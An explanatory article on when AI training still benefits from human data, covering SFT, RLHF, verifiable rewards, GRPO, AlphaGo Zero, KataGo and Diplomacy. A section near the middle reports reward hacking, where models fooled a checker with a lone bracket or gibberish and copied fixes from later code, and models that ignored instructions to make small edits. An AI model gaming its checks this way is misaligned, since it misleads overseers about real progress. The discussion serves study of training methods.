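# Which fields still gain from human-generated data at the AI frontier, and which have outgrown it

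## What kinds of data do people supply, and when has a field outgrown them?

Human-generated data is anything people produce that developers use to train or test an AI model. For a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, this includes the books, web pages and program code from which the model first learns language. It also includes material people make specifically for this purpose, such as worked answers, ratings, grading criteria, practice problems and exams. A model can also learn from its own attempts if something scores them. In the board game Go, the rules determine who wins, and a program that learned only by playing against itself came to beat the best program that had learned from human games. Models still learn to write short stories from what people write and prefer, because no rule determines which of two stories is better.

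Whether a field still needs human data depends on the kind of data. A program may gain nothing from more human examples of good work but still depend on people for the problems it practises on or the text it was first trained on.

### What people make, in the order it enters training

Training begins with pretraining, on text that people mostly wrote for other reasons. The Allen Institute for AI published all of the training data for its language model Olmo 3. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) drawn from web pages, academic PDFs, code repositories and other sources. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model so that the token the writer used gets a higher probability. The model learns grammar, facts and some ability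 to reason this way, but it doesn't learn a habit of doing what a user asks, since a web page may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

Demonstrations supply that habit. To make one, a person receives a prompt, such as a request to summarise an article, and writes the response the model should give. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors to label data and built a demonstration set of about 13,000 prompts. Training a model to reproduce such examples is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It uses next-token prediction again, on a small and carefully made set of texts. The model learns format, phrasing and the general shape of a good answer. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the training that follows pretraining,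 also uses SFT to make answers regular enough for an automatic checker to parse. Models can write the examples too. The SFT data for Olmo 3 includes model-written examples with long chains of reasoning, so a developer can use SFT without human demonstrations.

Writing an ideal answer is slow, and for tone or tact there may be no single ideal answer. Judging which of two answers is better is often much easier, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Such judgements are called preference data. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings of model outputs on about 33,000 prompts. The judgements are noisy. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers agreed with each other on the best of four texts about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Preference data can also come from forum upvotes or another model,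 according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a beginner's guide to language models.

A rubric is more explicit. It lists what a good answer must contain, and an expert usually writes it. For a question about a painkiller, it might require the answer to ask about other medicines and give the maximum daily dose. A second model then scores each answer against the list. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) includes a training run of this kind among its comparisons, with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge. The trained model learns whatever earns marks from that judge, which can drift from what the expert meant.

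Sometimes a person can write a task together with a checker, an automatic procedure that decides whether an attempt succeeded. In mathematics, this can be as simple as a problem and its reference answer. In *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025), the model earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise, regardless of its intermediate steps. For a programming task, the checker is usually a set of unit tests, small programs that run the model's code and compare its results with the expected ones. The task's writer doesn't have to show how to solve it.

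Test sets consist of questions and answers that people write and developers keep out of training, so that they can measure how well the model handles unfamiliar material. Ouyang and colleagues tested on prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. Ettinger and colleagues left some benchmarks untouched until Olmo 3 was finished. This precaution mattered because, in earlier research they cite, test questions had leaked into the training text and random rewards then appeared to work as well as correct ones.

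The order of training stages after SFT varies. The model in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) went through preference tuning and then reinforcement learning. The *Rufus-Air* recipe starts with reinforcement learning on reasoning, code and tool use, and uses human preferences last, for the open-ended qualities that no hard check covers.

### Resemblance and correctness

SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a checker scores a language model's own attempts, reward different things. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, set the two objectives side by side. Write x for the prompt, y* for the answer a person gave, and π(y | x) for the probability that the model answers x with y. In words close to theirs:

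- SFT: maximise the average of log π(y* | x) over the human examples.
- RLVR: maximise the average of C(x, y) over answers y that the model itself produces, where C is 1 if the checker accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't.

For the problem 17 × 6, a human solution might be "10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 = 42, total 102". Model A always writes the same two multiplications, then gives the total as 102 half the time and 92 the other half. Model B almost always writes "20 × 6 = 120, minus 18, total 102", and produces the human solution only once in a thousand attempts. Model A therefore gives the human text a probability of 0.5 (natural logarithm −0.69), and Model B gives it 0.001 (−6.9). A is far better by the SFT measure, but B is better by the RLVR measure because it passes every time and A passes half the time.

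A model that reproduced correct solutions exactly would always be correct, so a perfect fit would remove the conflict. Real training doesn't achieve a perfect fit, and SFT gives no special weight to the one token that determines the answer. Damani and colleagues saw the same split when they trained models to repair faulty Python programs. The SFT model made small edits like those of human programmers but struggled to fix the fault. The RLVR model passed more of the tests, but it did so by rewriting programs from scratch, despite instructions not to. They attribute this to the examples, which show the small size of an edit directly but its correctness only implicitly.

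RLVR makes successful attempts more probable, so it has nothing to reinforce when every attempt at a problem fails. Demonstrations can help in those cases. *SuperRL* (2025) trains the model to imitate a worked example when all of its attempts score zero, and reinforces the successes otherwise.

Where no checker exists, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds a substitute from preference data. Developers train a separate network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r that fits the choices people made. They usually assume that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), so equal scores mean an even chance and a one-point lead means about 73%. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Because the reward model is only an approximation, this training will turn up answers that it overrates, so developers subtract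 a penalty for moving too far from the SFT model. The gains can be large. Labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Labellers who had produced no training data showed about the same preference, which matters because a model can learn the quirks of the people who grade it. However, Ouyang and colleagues say that they fitted the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to human values at large.

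### Why imitation runs into a ceiling

A model that imitates a demonstrator can at best become as good as the demonstrator, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training after pretraining. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar limit for a group of people, assuming an idealised learner with unlimited data. If the model matches the group perfectly, it answers each prompt as a randomly chosen member would. Its expected score is then the average of the members' scores, which can't exceed the highest score in the group.

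The proof assumes that the model gives its answers in the same proportions as the people did, but a developer can change those proportions. Most language models have a setting called temperature, and near zero the model always gives its most probable answer. For example, three chess players might each find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise make one particular blunder, different for each player. In the pooled data, the best move has 40% and each blunder has 20%. A model that samples in these proportions is right 40% of the time, as the players were, while a model that always picks the most common move is right every time. But if all three players made the same blunder, it would have 60% of the pool, and the second model would always blunder.

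Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on human games from the website Lichess. Models that learned only from players rated up to 1000, or up to 1300, reached about 1500 when they played at a temperature near zero. A model that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. The likely reason is that weak players' mistakes vary more than those of better players, and the variety of moves in the data did shrink as the rating limit rose. Voting can therefore lift a model above the players it learned from by removing their errors, but the researchers say this is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not have devised.

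*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds two more ways for an imitator to beat each of its sources. It can follow lawyers on law and cryptographers on codes, which works if people write more about what they know. It can also combine facts that no one person knew all of. The experiments used simulated experts and invented facts, so the model could not have been trained on the material before. With 100 experts who each had a fifth of the facts right and made independent errors, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. Assuming independent errors favours the model, since real people share misconceptions.

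Filtering also raises the level a model can reach. For their story-writing experiment, Damani and colleagues kept only the Reddit stories that readers had scored highly, so the model imitated the better stories rather than typical ones. A developer can repeat the process on the model's own output by keeping the good answers, training on them and generating again. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this among the methods that have worked. It can make a model better than the people whose data it started from, but by then the improvement comes from the selection, and the procedure is essentially reinforcement learning.

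### Testing whether a field has outgrown its human data

A field can be said to have outgrown a kind of data when adding more of it no longer raises the best performance reached. Researchers can test this by training the same model with and without the data, then comparing how fast each run learns, where it levels off, and how it approaches the task.

The model for such a comparison is AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind announced in 2017 and that learned by self-play, without human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a second network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-play program beat it within the first 24 hours of training. The gap in prediction suggests that the self-play program had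 learned a different way to play. The comparison doesn't show how human games would affect a program that then trained by self-play, because the human-trained network only imitated.

That case needs a third run, with training on demonstrations first and reinforcement learning afterwards. The table gives invented pass rates (the share of attempts the checker accepts) for a run with no demonstrations and for two possible outcomes of the third run.

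| Reinforcement learning steps | No demonstrations | Demonstrations first, same final level | Demonstrations first, lower final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 40% | 40% |
| 500 | 50% | 70% | 62% |
| 2,000 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 85% | 85% | 70% |

Someone who stopped training at 500 steps would conclude that the demonstrations add 12 to 20 points, but by 10,000 steps they either add nothing or lower the score by 15 points. The loss can arise if the examples narrow what the model tries, so that it refines the human method and seldom finds a better one. A penalty for straying from the SFT model, like the one in RLHF, would also discourage it from trying other methods. Even when the demonstrations add nothing by the end, they have saved a good deal of computing, which may be reason enough to buy them.

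The length of training matters in real experiments too. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) found that 1,200 correct demonstrations lifted a model from 0.311 to 0.785 on the hard part of a benchmark, while 15 steps of RLVR alone left it at 0.314. Sixty steps of RLVR after the demonstrations added 0.22 points on familiar problems, too little to distinguish from zero, and 0.33 on problems of a somewhat different kind. Sixty steps is a short run, and when Ettinger and colleagues continued one of their reinforcement learning runs for another 21 days, the model kept improving. But a longer run might not have helped here, because most of the remaining errors were the same in every attempt, which leaves few successes to reinforce.

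Whether a field has outgrown human data also depends on what one measures. In the Python repairs, human examples seem to add little if tests are the only measure, but they still matter to a programmer who wants a two-line fix. Models trained "without demonstrations" have also usually seen some earlier in training. Ettinger and colleagues trained one version of Olmo 3 by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, with no SFT stage. That base model had already been pretrained on trillions of tokens, then trained further on data into which the developers had deliberately mixed instructions and worked reasoning.

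## What must be true of a task before a model can learn it without being shown?

A Sudoku grid can take an hour to fill in but only a minute to check. Someone who has never seen a worked example can therefore practise alone by checking each finished grid against the rules. AI researcher Jason Wei proposed "verifier's law" in a 2025 post, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. It holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify.

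If the law is right, it largely explains why some fields have outgrown human demonstrations. But a model may learn nothing from a task that is very easy to verify, so the law needs some additions.

### What the law claims

Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, checking a solution takes seconds, a machine can check many at once, the result closely tracks the solution's quality, and the check gives a score that can rank solutions, not just a yes or no.

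Graders need to agree on which of two answers is better, or some updates will push the model one way and some the other. Grading also has to be fast, because its speed determines how much practice the model gets. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason by RLVR with no SFT stage. Its training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, about 5.3 million in total. A person who spent five minutes marking each attempt would need about 220 working years. Even automatic checks can be too slow. DeepSeek made little use of large-scale reinforcement learning for software engineering because evaluation took too long, and it reported no large improvement there over its earlier model. People can often speed up checking by writing an answer key or a good set of tests in advance.

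Wei's evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weak because there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks to compare with. As Wei notes, a benchmark that lacked the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The law also excludes impossible tasks but doesn't define what makes a task possible for a given model at the start of training.

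Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar argument in terms of practice in November 2025. He asked whether a model can start a new attempt, make many attempts, and be rewarded for them automatically. The first two conditions do not appear in Wei's list. Karpathy also drew a more modest conclusion, that the more verifiable a task is, the more amenable it is to automation.

An earlier post on the Educating Silicon blog, *Where is the world rich in feedback?*, ranked fields by how quickly and cheaply they supply feedback. It pointed out that a pass-or-fail checker doesn't show a model how to fix a failed answer, and supposed that mathematics and code had needed extra supervision of the intermediate steps. After DeepSeek published its results a few weeks later, the blog added a correction saying that rewarding the outcome was enough.

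### How a model learns from a score

R1-Zero learned by Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that DeepSeek researchers had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The method it replaced trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict how well an attempt will score. GRPO does without that network by comparing attempts at the same task:

1. The model attempts one task several times. R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each question.
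2. The checker scores each attempt, for example 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. This gives the attempt's advantage, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation, where r is the attempt's score.
5. It raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. A cap on the size of each change, and often a penalty for straying from an earlier version of the model, keep the updates small.

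If two of eight attempts pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58. The model shifts towards whatever the two successes did differently.

If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the mean and the formula gives 0 divided by 0. Standard implementations then set the advantage to zero, according to *SCOPE-RL* (2026). Others add a small constant to the denominator, and *BV-Blend* (2026) proves that this also gives zero. The same happens if all eight attempts pass, so the model learns nothing from a group of identical scores. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that the most common reason for identical scores is that every attempt was wrong. The training recipe in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

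A graded score can avoid the problem. If the checker measures how fast a program runs, eight mediocre programs will usually get eight different scores, and the model can learn from the best. Wei suggests that averaging yes-or-no results over many examples also produces a continuous score. The average measures the model's overall ability, but it doesn't help with a single task that the model always fails.

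Between the extremes, a model can learn more at some pass rates than at others. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves, for pass-or-fail scores and a version of GRPO without the penalty, that the limit on the size of the update from a task is proportional to the standard deviation of its scores. This limit is highest when half the attempts pass. When only one attempt in 64 passes, that success has an advantage of +7.9, but each of the 63 failures has only −0.13, and the limit is about a quarter of its maximum.

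### Getting the first success

If a model passes a task with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 64 attempts, a pass rate of 2% gives a 73% chance. A pass rate of 0.01% gives 0.6%, so the model would learn from only about one in every 157 sets of attempts. Doubling the attempts to 128 doubles the computation but raises the chance to only 1.3%.

People who build tasks have settled on similar numbers. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, gathered the views of 18 people at AI labs and at companies that make RL environments, the simulated workplaces and problem settings in which models practise. Several wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One founder added that a task with a pass rate of zero might be impossible, unless another person had solved it without seeing the answer.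 A human solution can therefore show that a task is solvable, even if the model never trains on that solution.

A model's first successes usually come from what it learned in pretraining. Before any reinforcement learning, the model that became R1-Zero already scored 15.6% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and training raised its score to 77.9%. Model size alone doesn't determine whether such training will work. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate the result, lists a 7-billion-parameter Xiaomi model that scored 56.4% on the same competition after reinforcement learning directly from its base model. DeepSeek's own attempt with another developer's 32-billion-parameter base model had reached 47.0%. What the base model learned in pretraining may matter more than its size, though the two training runs surely differed in other ways too.

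Where pretraining isn't enough, a few demonstrations can have a very large effect. Suppose a small set of worked examples lifts the pass rate from 0.01% to 2%. The share of 64-attempt groups with at least one success then rises from 0.6% to 73%. A second set that lifted the pass rate from 2% to 20% would raise that share to almost 100%. The model would learn faster, but it could have reached 20% through its own practice. This is why demonstrations can be essential at the start of training and still have no effect on the final level. StarCraft seems to be a task where they were essential at the start. According to *Where is the world rich in feedback?*, DeepMind's AlphaStar learned the video game partly through self-play but needed human games to get started.

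Demonstrations can also set back a model that already succeeds often. To make the model's reasoning easier to read, DeepSeek fine-tuned R1-Zero's base model on a few thousand conversational examples. The first reported version scored 59.0% on AIME, well below R1-Zero's 77.9%. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the drop to the small size of the example set. Further training raised the final model's score to 79.8%.

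A developer can also get a model to its first success by starting with easier tasks, or by helping the model during its attempts and later removing the help. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) proposes a version of the latter, which adds a small scaffold to the network while it samples answers to tasks it otherwise always fails. These methods can't replace demonstrations for every task. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that SFT is more practical than reinforcement learning where good examples are easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to get.

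### Repeatable attempts and a ladder of tasks

GRPO attributes differences in score to differences between attempts, which only makes sense if every attempt starts from the same state. For a programming task, the developer can restore the original files and run the model again. But a real customer will remember the first negotiation during the second. If the model negotiates with a different customer instead, a better result might only mean that customer was easier to persuade.

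Attempts also have to take little time and money to make and check, since a model with a 2% pass rate needs 50 of them on average for one success. Wei's example of a task that is hard to verify is proposing a new diet, which anyone can do in a moment, though it would take years to find out whether the diet benefits the general population. A language model could write many diets in a day without learning which was best.

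A developer also needs more than one good task, because a model that learns a task will soon pass it every time and gain nothing more from it. One interviewee told Barber and Denain that a developer might want a mix of tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%. Practice on the easier ones makes some of the 0% tasks learnable, and once a task reaches about 70%, the developer might replace it with a harder one. The builders accept tasks with pass rates well below the 50% at which GRPO can learn most because a task that starts at 2% will be useful for longer.

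Training on progressively harder tasks works only if success on one level raises the pass rate on the next, so the tasks need to draw on common skills. Another interviewee made this point, and a founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to create but transfer less well to other abilities. In self-play, the program always has suitable tasks because its opponent is about as strong as itself. Elsewhere, a person or another model has to produce them. DeepSeek concluded that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power matter more than large-scale human annotation. That is a strong claim about demonstrations, but hard questions with reference answers are often human-generated data too.

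### When the checker accepts the wrong thing

If the checker accepts something that isn't a solution, the model will learn to produce that too. Researchers call getting a high score without doing the intended task reward hacking. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a small language model checked another model's answers to mathematics problems. The model being trained learned to produce a single character, such as an opening curly bracket, or a long run of meaningless text, which the checker accepted. Accuracy on a separate evaluation fell, and the training eventually collapsed. In programming tasks, models have looked up the fix in later versions of the same code.

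Suppose 2% of a model's attempts are real solutions and another 10% are exploits that the checker accepts. Only one in six rewarded attempts is then a real solution, but GRPO gives solutions and exploits the same advantage. If training raised both in proportion until every attempt passed, real solutions would rise from 2% of attempts to 17%, and exploits from 10% to 83%. The developer would see the pass rate climb from 12% to 100%, and training would appear to have been very successful unless someone read the attempts.

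Reinforcement learning may also make an exploit more common relative to an honest solution. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) gives a formula for the simplest case, in which the model trains by small steps and no other task affects the result. Let π₁ and π₂ be the probabilities of two responses that earn the same reward, and V the total pass rate. The logarithm of the ratio π₁/π₂ changes at a rate proportional to (π₁ − π₂)(1 − V). With one exploit at 10%, one solution at 2% and V at 12%, this is 0.08 × 0.88, or about 0.07. The rate is positive, so the exploit's initial lead of five to one keeps growing as long as some attempts still fail. This happens because the model samples the exploit more often and so reinforces it more often. If the solution had been more common at the start, its lead would have grown instead. Demonstrations that make honest attempts more common before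 reinforcement learning begins might therefore protect against a weak checker, as well as helping the model to its first success.

Long training also gives a model more chances to find rare exploits. In a run as long as R1-Zero's, an exploit that occurs in one of every 10,000 attempts would appear about 530 times, even if training never made it more common.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning only brings out exploits that the base model already used or amplifies them. Li and colleagues tested the question on a very small model that multiplied single digits. For each of 64 problems, the checker accepted the right answer and one particular wrong one. Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of accepted answers, averaged over the problems. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training reduced this share to 2.5%, because each rejection on another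 problem lowered that answer's probability across the whole model. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64, the share ended at 16%, too close to the starting point to call an increase. But with a larger training step, it rose by about 60 percentage points, with an increase in all ten runs.

An occasional mistake in an answer key may therefore do little damage, while a trick that works on every task is dangerous. Li and colleagues cite other results consistent with this. In one, noise of up to 20% in the checker lowered performance by no more than a point, and in another, systematic errors slowed training, stalled it or made it collapse. In their own experiment, two repairs to the checker that removed the same number of errors produced true accuracies up to 38 points apart. That experiment used multiplication with 100 possible answers, which is very different from a real workplace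 task, but the advice to look first for mistakes that the model repeats across problems seems sensible.

DeepSeek used fixed rules to score reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit learned reward models during long training. It had no such rules for general helpfulness, so it used preference-based rewards, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage, because it had found that more steps could lead to reward hacking. A weak checker can thus be useful in a short run but harmful in a long one. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, and one said that checking for it takes many rounds of revision.

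### The conditions as predictions

A field that meets all the conditions below should be able to outgrow demonstrations, though people may still have to write its tasks and checkers. The consequences of failing a condition depend on which one it is. Money can make up for slow checking, for example, but training won't help if every attempt scores zero.

| Condition | What to ask about a field | Prediction if the answer is no |
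|---|---|---|
| Clear objective | Do competent people agree on which result is better? | Human preferences and rubrics keep their value |
| Cheap checking | Can a machine score millions of attempts at an affordable cost? | Reinforcement learning stays small in scale, and demonstrations keep their value |
| Checker that is hard to hack | Does a high score reliably mean a real solution? | Longer training brings more exploits, and people must keep auditing the checker |
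| Pass rate above zero at the start | Does the model succeed at least once in about 64 or 128 attempts? | The model needs demonstrations, easier tasks or some other help to get started |
| Cheap, repeatable attempts | Can the model return to the same starting point and try again at little cost? | Developers need demonstrations or a good simulator |
| Large supply of graded tasks | Are there many related tasks, from easy to very hard? | Progress stalls, and new tasks are worth more than new demonstrations |

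## Why did Go and chess stop needing human games when Diplomacy did not?

Go and chess both meet all six conditions. A computer can score millions of games by the rules, a program can't get credit for a win without winning, and self-play supplies opponents of the right strength.

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players fight for control of Europe. Researchers reported in 2022 that, in a tournament with human players, a program that had learned only by self-play ranked 32nd of 43, while the programs in first and third place had also learned from human games. Yet Diplomacy seems to meet the conditions too, since its rules determine every player's score and a computer can simulate a game with little computation.

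Self-play measures how well a program does against copies of itself. In Go and chess, a program that improves by this measure nearly always improves against people too. In Diplomacy, a player needs other players' cooperation, and the rules don't show how people usually cooperate.

### How AlphaGo Zero finds better moves than its own

Earlier versions of AlphaGo trained on thousands of games by amateurs and professionals (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, learned to predict experts' moves and then improved through self-play. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves. It had no expert moves to imitate, so it used a search algorithm to find good moves.

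The program has a single neural network. For any board position, the network gives a probability p(a) for each possible move a, and a prediction v of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Silver and colleagues describe a loop that uses these outputs and then improves them:

1. Before each move, a tree search explores 1,600 possible continuations of the game. It favours moves that have led to good positions so far, and also moves that the network rates highly but the search has seldom tried.
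2. When a continuation reaches a new position, the network predicts the result from there. The search averages these predictions for each move, so a move that looked good at first drops back if the positions after it are bad.
3. The search returns to the better moves more and more often. Each move's share of the visits, π(a), gives a new set of move probabilities, which are usually much better than the network's own. The program picks its move from these.
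4. When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
5. Training adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a), plus a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large. This brings the predicted result closer to the real one, and the network's move probabilities closer to those of the search.
6. The next games use the improved network, and the loop starts again.

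Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%. The search finds that A loses a large group of stones a few moves later, so of the 1,600 continuations it tries, only 300 start with A and 1,200 start with B. Training then moves the network's probabilities towards those shares, 19% for A and 75% for B. In similar positions, the network will now suggest B immediately, and the search can use its 1,600 continuations to look further ahead.

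The formula's move term has the same form as SFT. AlphaGo Zero still learns by imitation, but it imitates its own search, which improves whenever the network does, so the limit on what it can learn this way rises during training. The rules make this possible because they give the search an exact simulator and every game a correct result. Without those results, the network would learn only from its own predictions, and its mistakes could persist.

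DeepMind used two safeguards. It added random noise to the move probabilities so that the search would try some moves the network had given a low probability. It also required each new version of the network to win more than 55% of 400 games against the best version so far before using it to generate self-play games.

In three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. After three hours it focused on capturing stones, as human beginners do. It later discovered corner sequences that professionals use, and eventually chose previously unknown variations over them. But it learned about ladders, captures that can run across the whole board, only late in training, while human beginners learn about them early. People had given it the rules, a network suited to a grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game.

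### How much of the gain came from dropping human games?

The fairest comparison is still between the self-taught program and a network of the same design trained on human games from the online Go server KGS. The human-trained network predicted 60.4% of the moves in games kept out of its training, more than any earlier program. It started out stronger but lost to the self-taught program within a day. Since the two networks had the same design, the difference in strength must come from how they learned.

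The matches against older versions of AlphaGo are more famous but harder to interpret. AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training, although AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero won a match by 100 games to 0, using four of Google's AI chips while AlphaGo Lee used 48. But AlphaGo Lee had an older network design. When Silver and colleagues trained old and new designs on the same set of games, a newer type of network added more than 600 points of Elo, a rating scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Merging AlphaGo Lee's two networks into one added about 600 more. A 1,200-point lead would mean winning about 999 of 1,000 games. If those gains carried over to the match, the new design could explain the 100–0 result even if self-play contributed nothing.

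AlphaGo Master comes closer to a test of demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning. It had the same network design, learning algorithm and type of search as AlphaGo Zero, but its training began with human games. In January 2017, it beat leading professionals 60–0 online. DeepMind then trained a larger AlphaGo Zero for 40 days, on 29 million games of self-play. This version had an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 4,858 for Master. It won their match 89–11, close to the score of about 87% that the ratings imply.

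The match shows that a program can reach the highest known level without human games, but not that human games do any harm. Master also used hand-designed features to describe the position and fast simulated games to help evaluate it, and either of these could have lowered its level. Testing whether human games do harm would require training a copy of AlphaGo Zero that differed only in starting from human games.

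*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). The program, AlphaZero, used almost the same settings for all three games and no longer relied on the symmetry of the Go board. In chess, it passed Stockfish, a champion program, after four hours of training. During those hours, 5,000 chips generated games, which would have taken one chip more than two years. In a 100-game match against Stockfish at one minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

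Stockfish didn't learn by imitating human games either. It evaluated positions using features that grandmasters had helped design and weights that programmers had carefully tuned, so the match is evidence that a program can do without this kind of human knowledge. The openings are better evidence about human games. AlphaZero found each of the 12 most common human openings for itself and played it often during training, so it could learn through practice whatever human games could have taught it about those openings.

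In theory, this is expected in Go and chess because both are two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Such games have a minimax strategy, which guarantees a fair result on average against any opponent. With enough computing power and a suitable algorithm, self-play converges to it. A copy of the program can exploit its weaknesses, and training then tends to remove them. The program can therefore prepare for human opponents without seeing any human games. In practice, though, self-play removes only the weaknesses it encounters.

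### Opponents that self-play never produced

Self-play left a serious weakness in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, yet it won more than 97% of its games when KataGo was searching deeply enough to be superhuman. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware.

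The new program was bad enough at Go to lose to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture. A Go expert on the team studied the games and learned to do the same without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and beat it even after giving it a nine-stone head start. A professional with that head start would almost never lose. Other strong Go programs had the same weakness.

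KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions in which the trap was already under way. That share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more versions of the trap. KataGo soon defended well against the original attacker. But *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that one of its newly trained attackers won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, even though KataGo was searching deeply.

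They also trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender could beat every attacker from the earlier rounds, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, beat it in 81% of games when the defender used a moderate amount of search. Replacing KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer didn't remove the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that self-play itself is the cause. A program that only plays opponents with its own strength and way of reasoning may explore too little, and settle on a way of judging groups of stones that works in its own games but fails on rings.

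Training on ordinary human games would probably have protected KataGo less than training on games aimed directly at the trap, and even thousands of those protected it only against the versions of the trap it had practised on. Human games do come from players who think differently from KataGo, and people easily learn to avoid the trap. But enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019 and, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before, so such positions are probably rare in ordinary human games. Neither team trained a version of KataGo on human games to find out whether they would help.

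The human contribution that helped KataGo was a set of starting positions, chosen because the program misjudged them. KataGo had to work out the right replies itself, so the positions were practice tasks rather than demonstrations. Go has outgrown human games in terms of average strength, but people can still improve a program's play against unusual opponents by finding positions for it to practise.

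### Why self-play is not enough in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. Each turn, all players secretly write orders for their armies and fleets, then reveal them together. A unit can move, hold its ground or support another unit, including one that belongs to another player. A lone attack on a defended place usually fails, so players need allies, even though only one of them can win outright. The experiments here used the "no-press" version, in which players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

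A Diplomacy player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders in a turn, far too many for a search like AlphaGo Zero's to list. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this alone made human games necessary by building DORA, a program that used no human data. DORA's network generates a few promising sets of orders, and a search then calculates how to choose among them given the other players' options. DORA also randomly changes the orders of a few neighbouring units in good candidates and keeps any change that does better. Small changes to good orders are much more likely to be useful than random orders, so DORA can find moves that its network would almost never generate.

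In a popular two-player version of the game, France against Austria, this was enough. DORA played 26 games against top human players, winning all 13 as Austria and scoring 73% as France, the much harder side. Its overall score, corrected for luck, was 78%. Like KataGo, it was superhuman but still had weaknesses, and a program trained specifically to beat it won about 90% of their games. DORA's results against humans still show that a very large number of possible moves doesn't make human games necessary.

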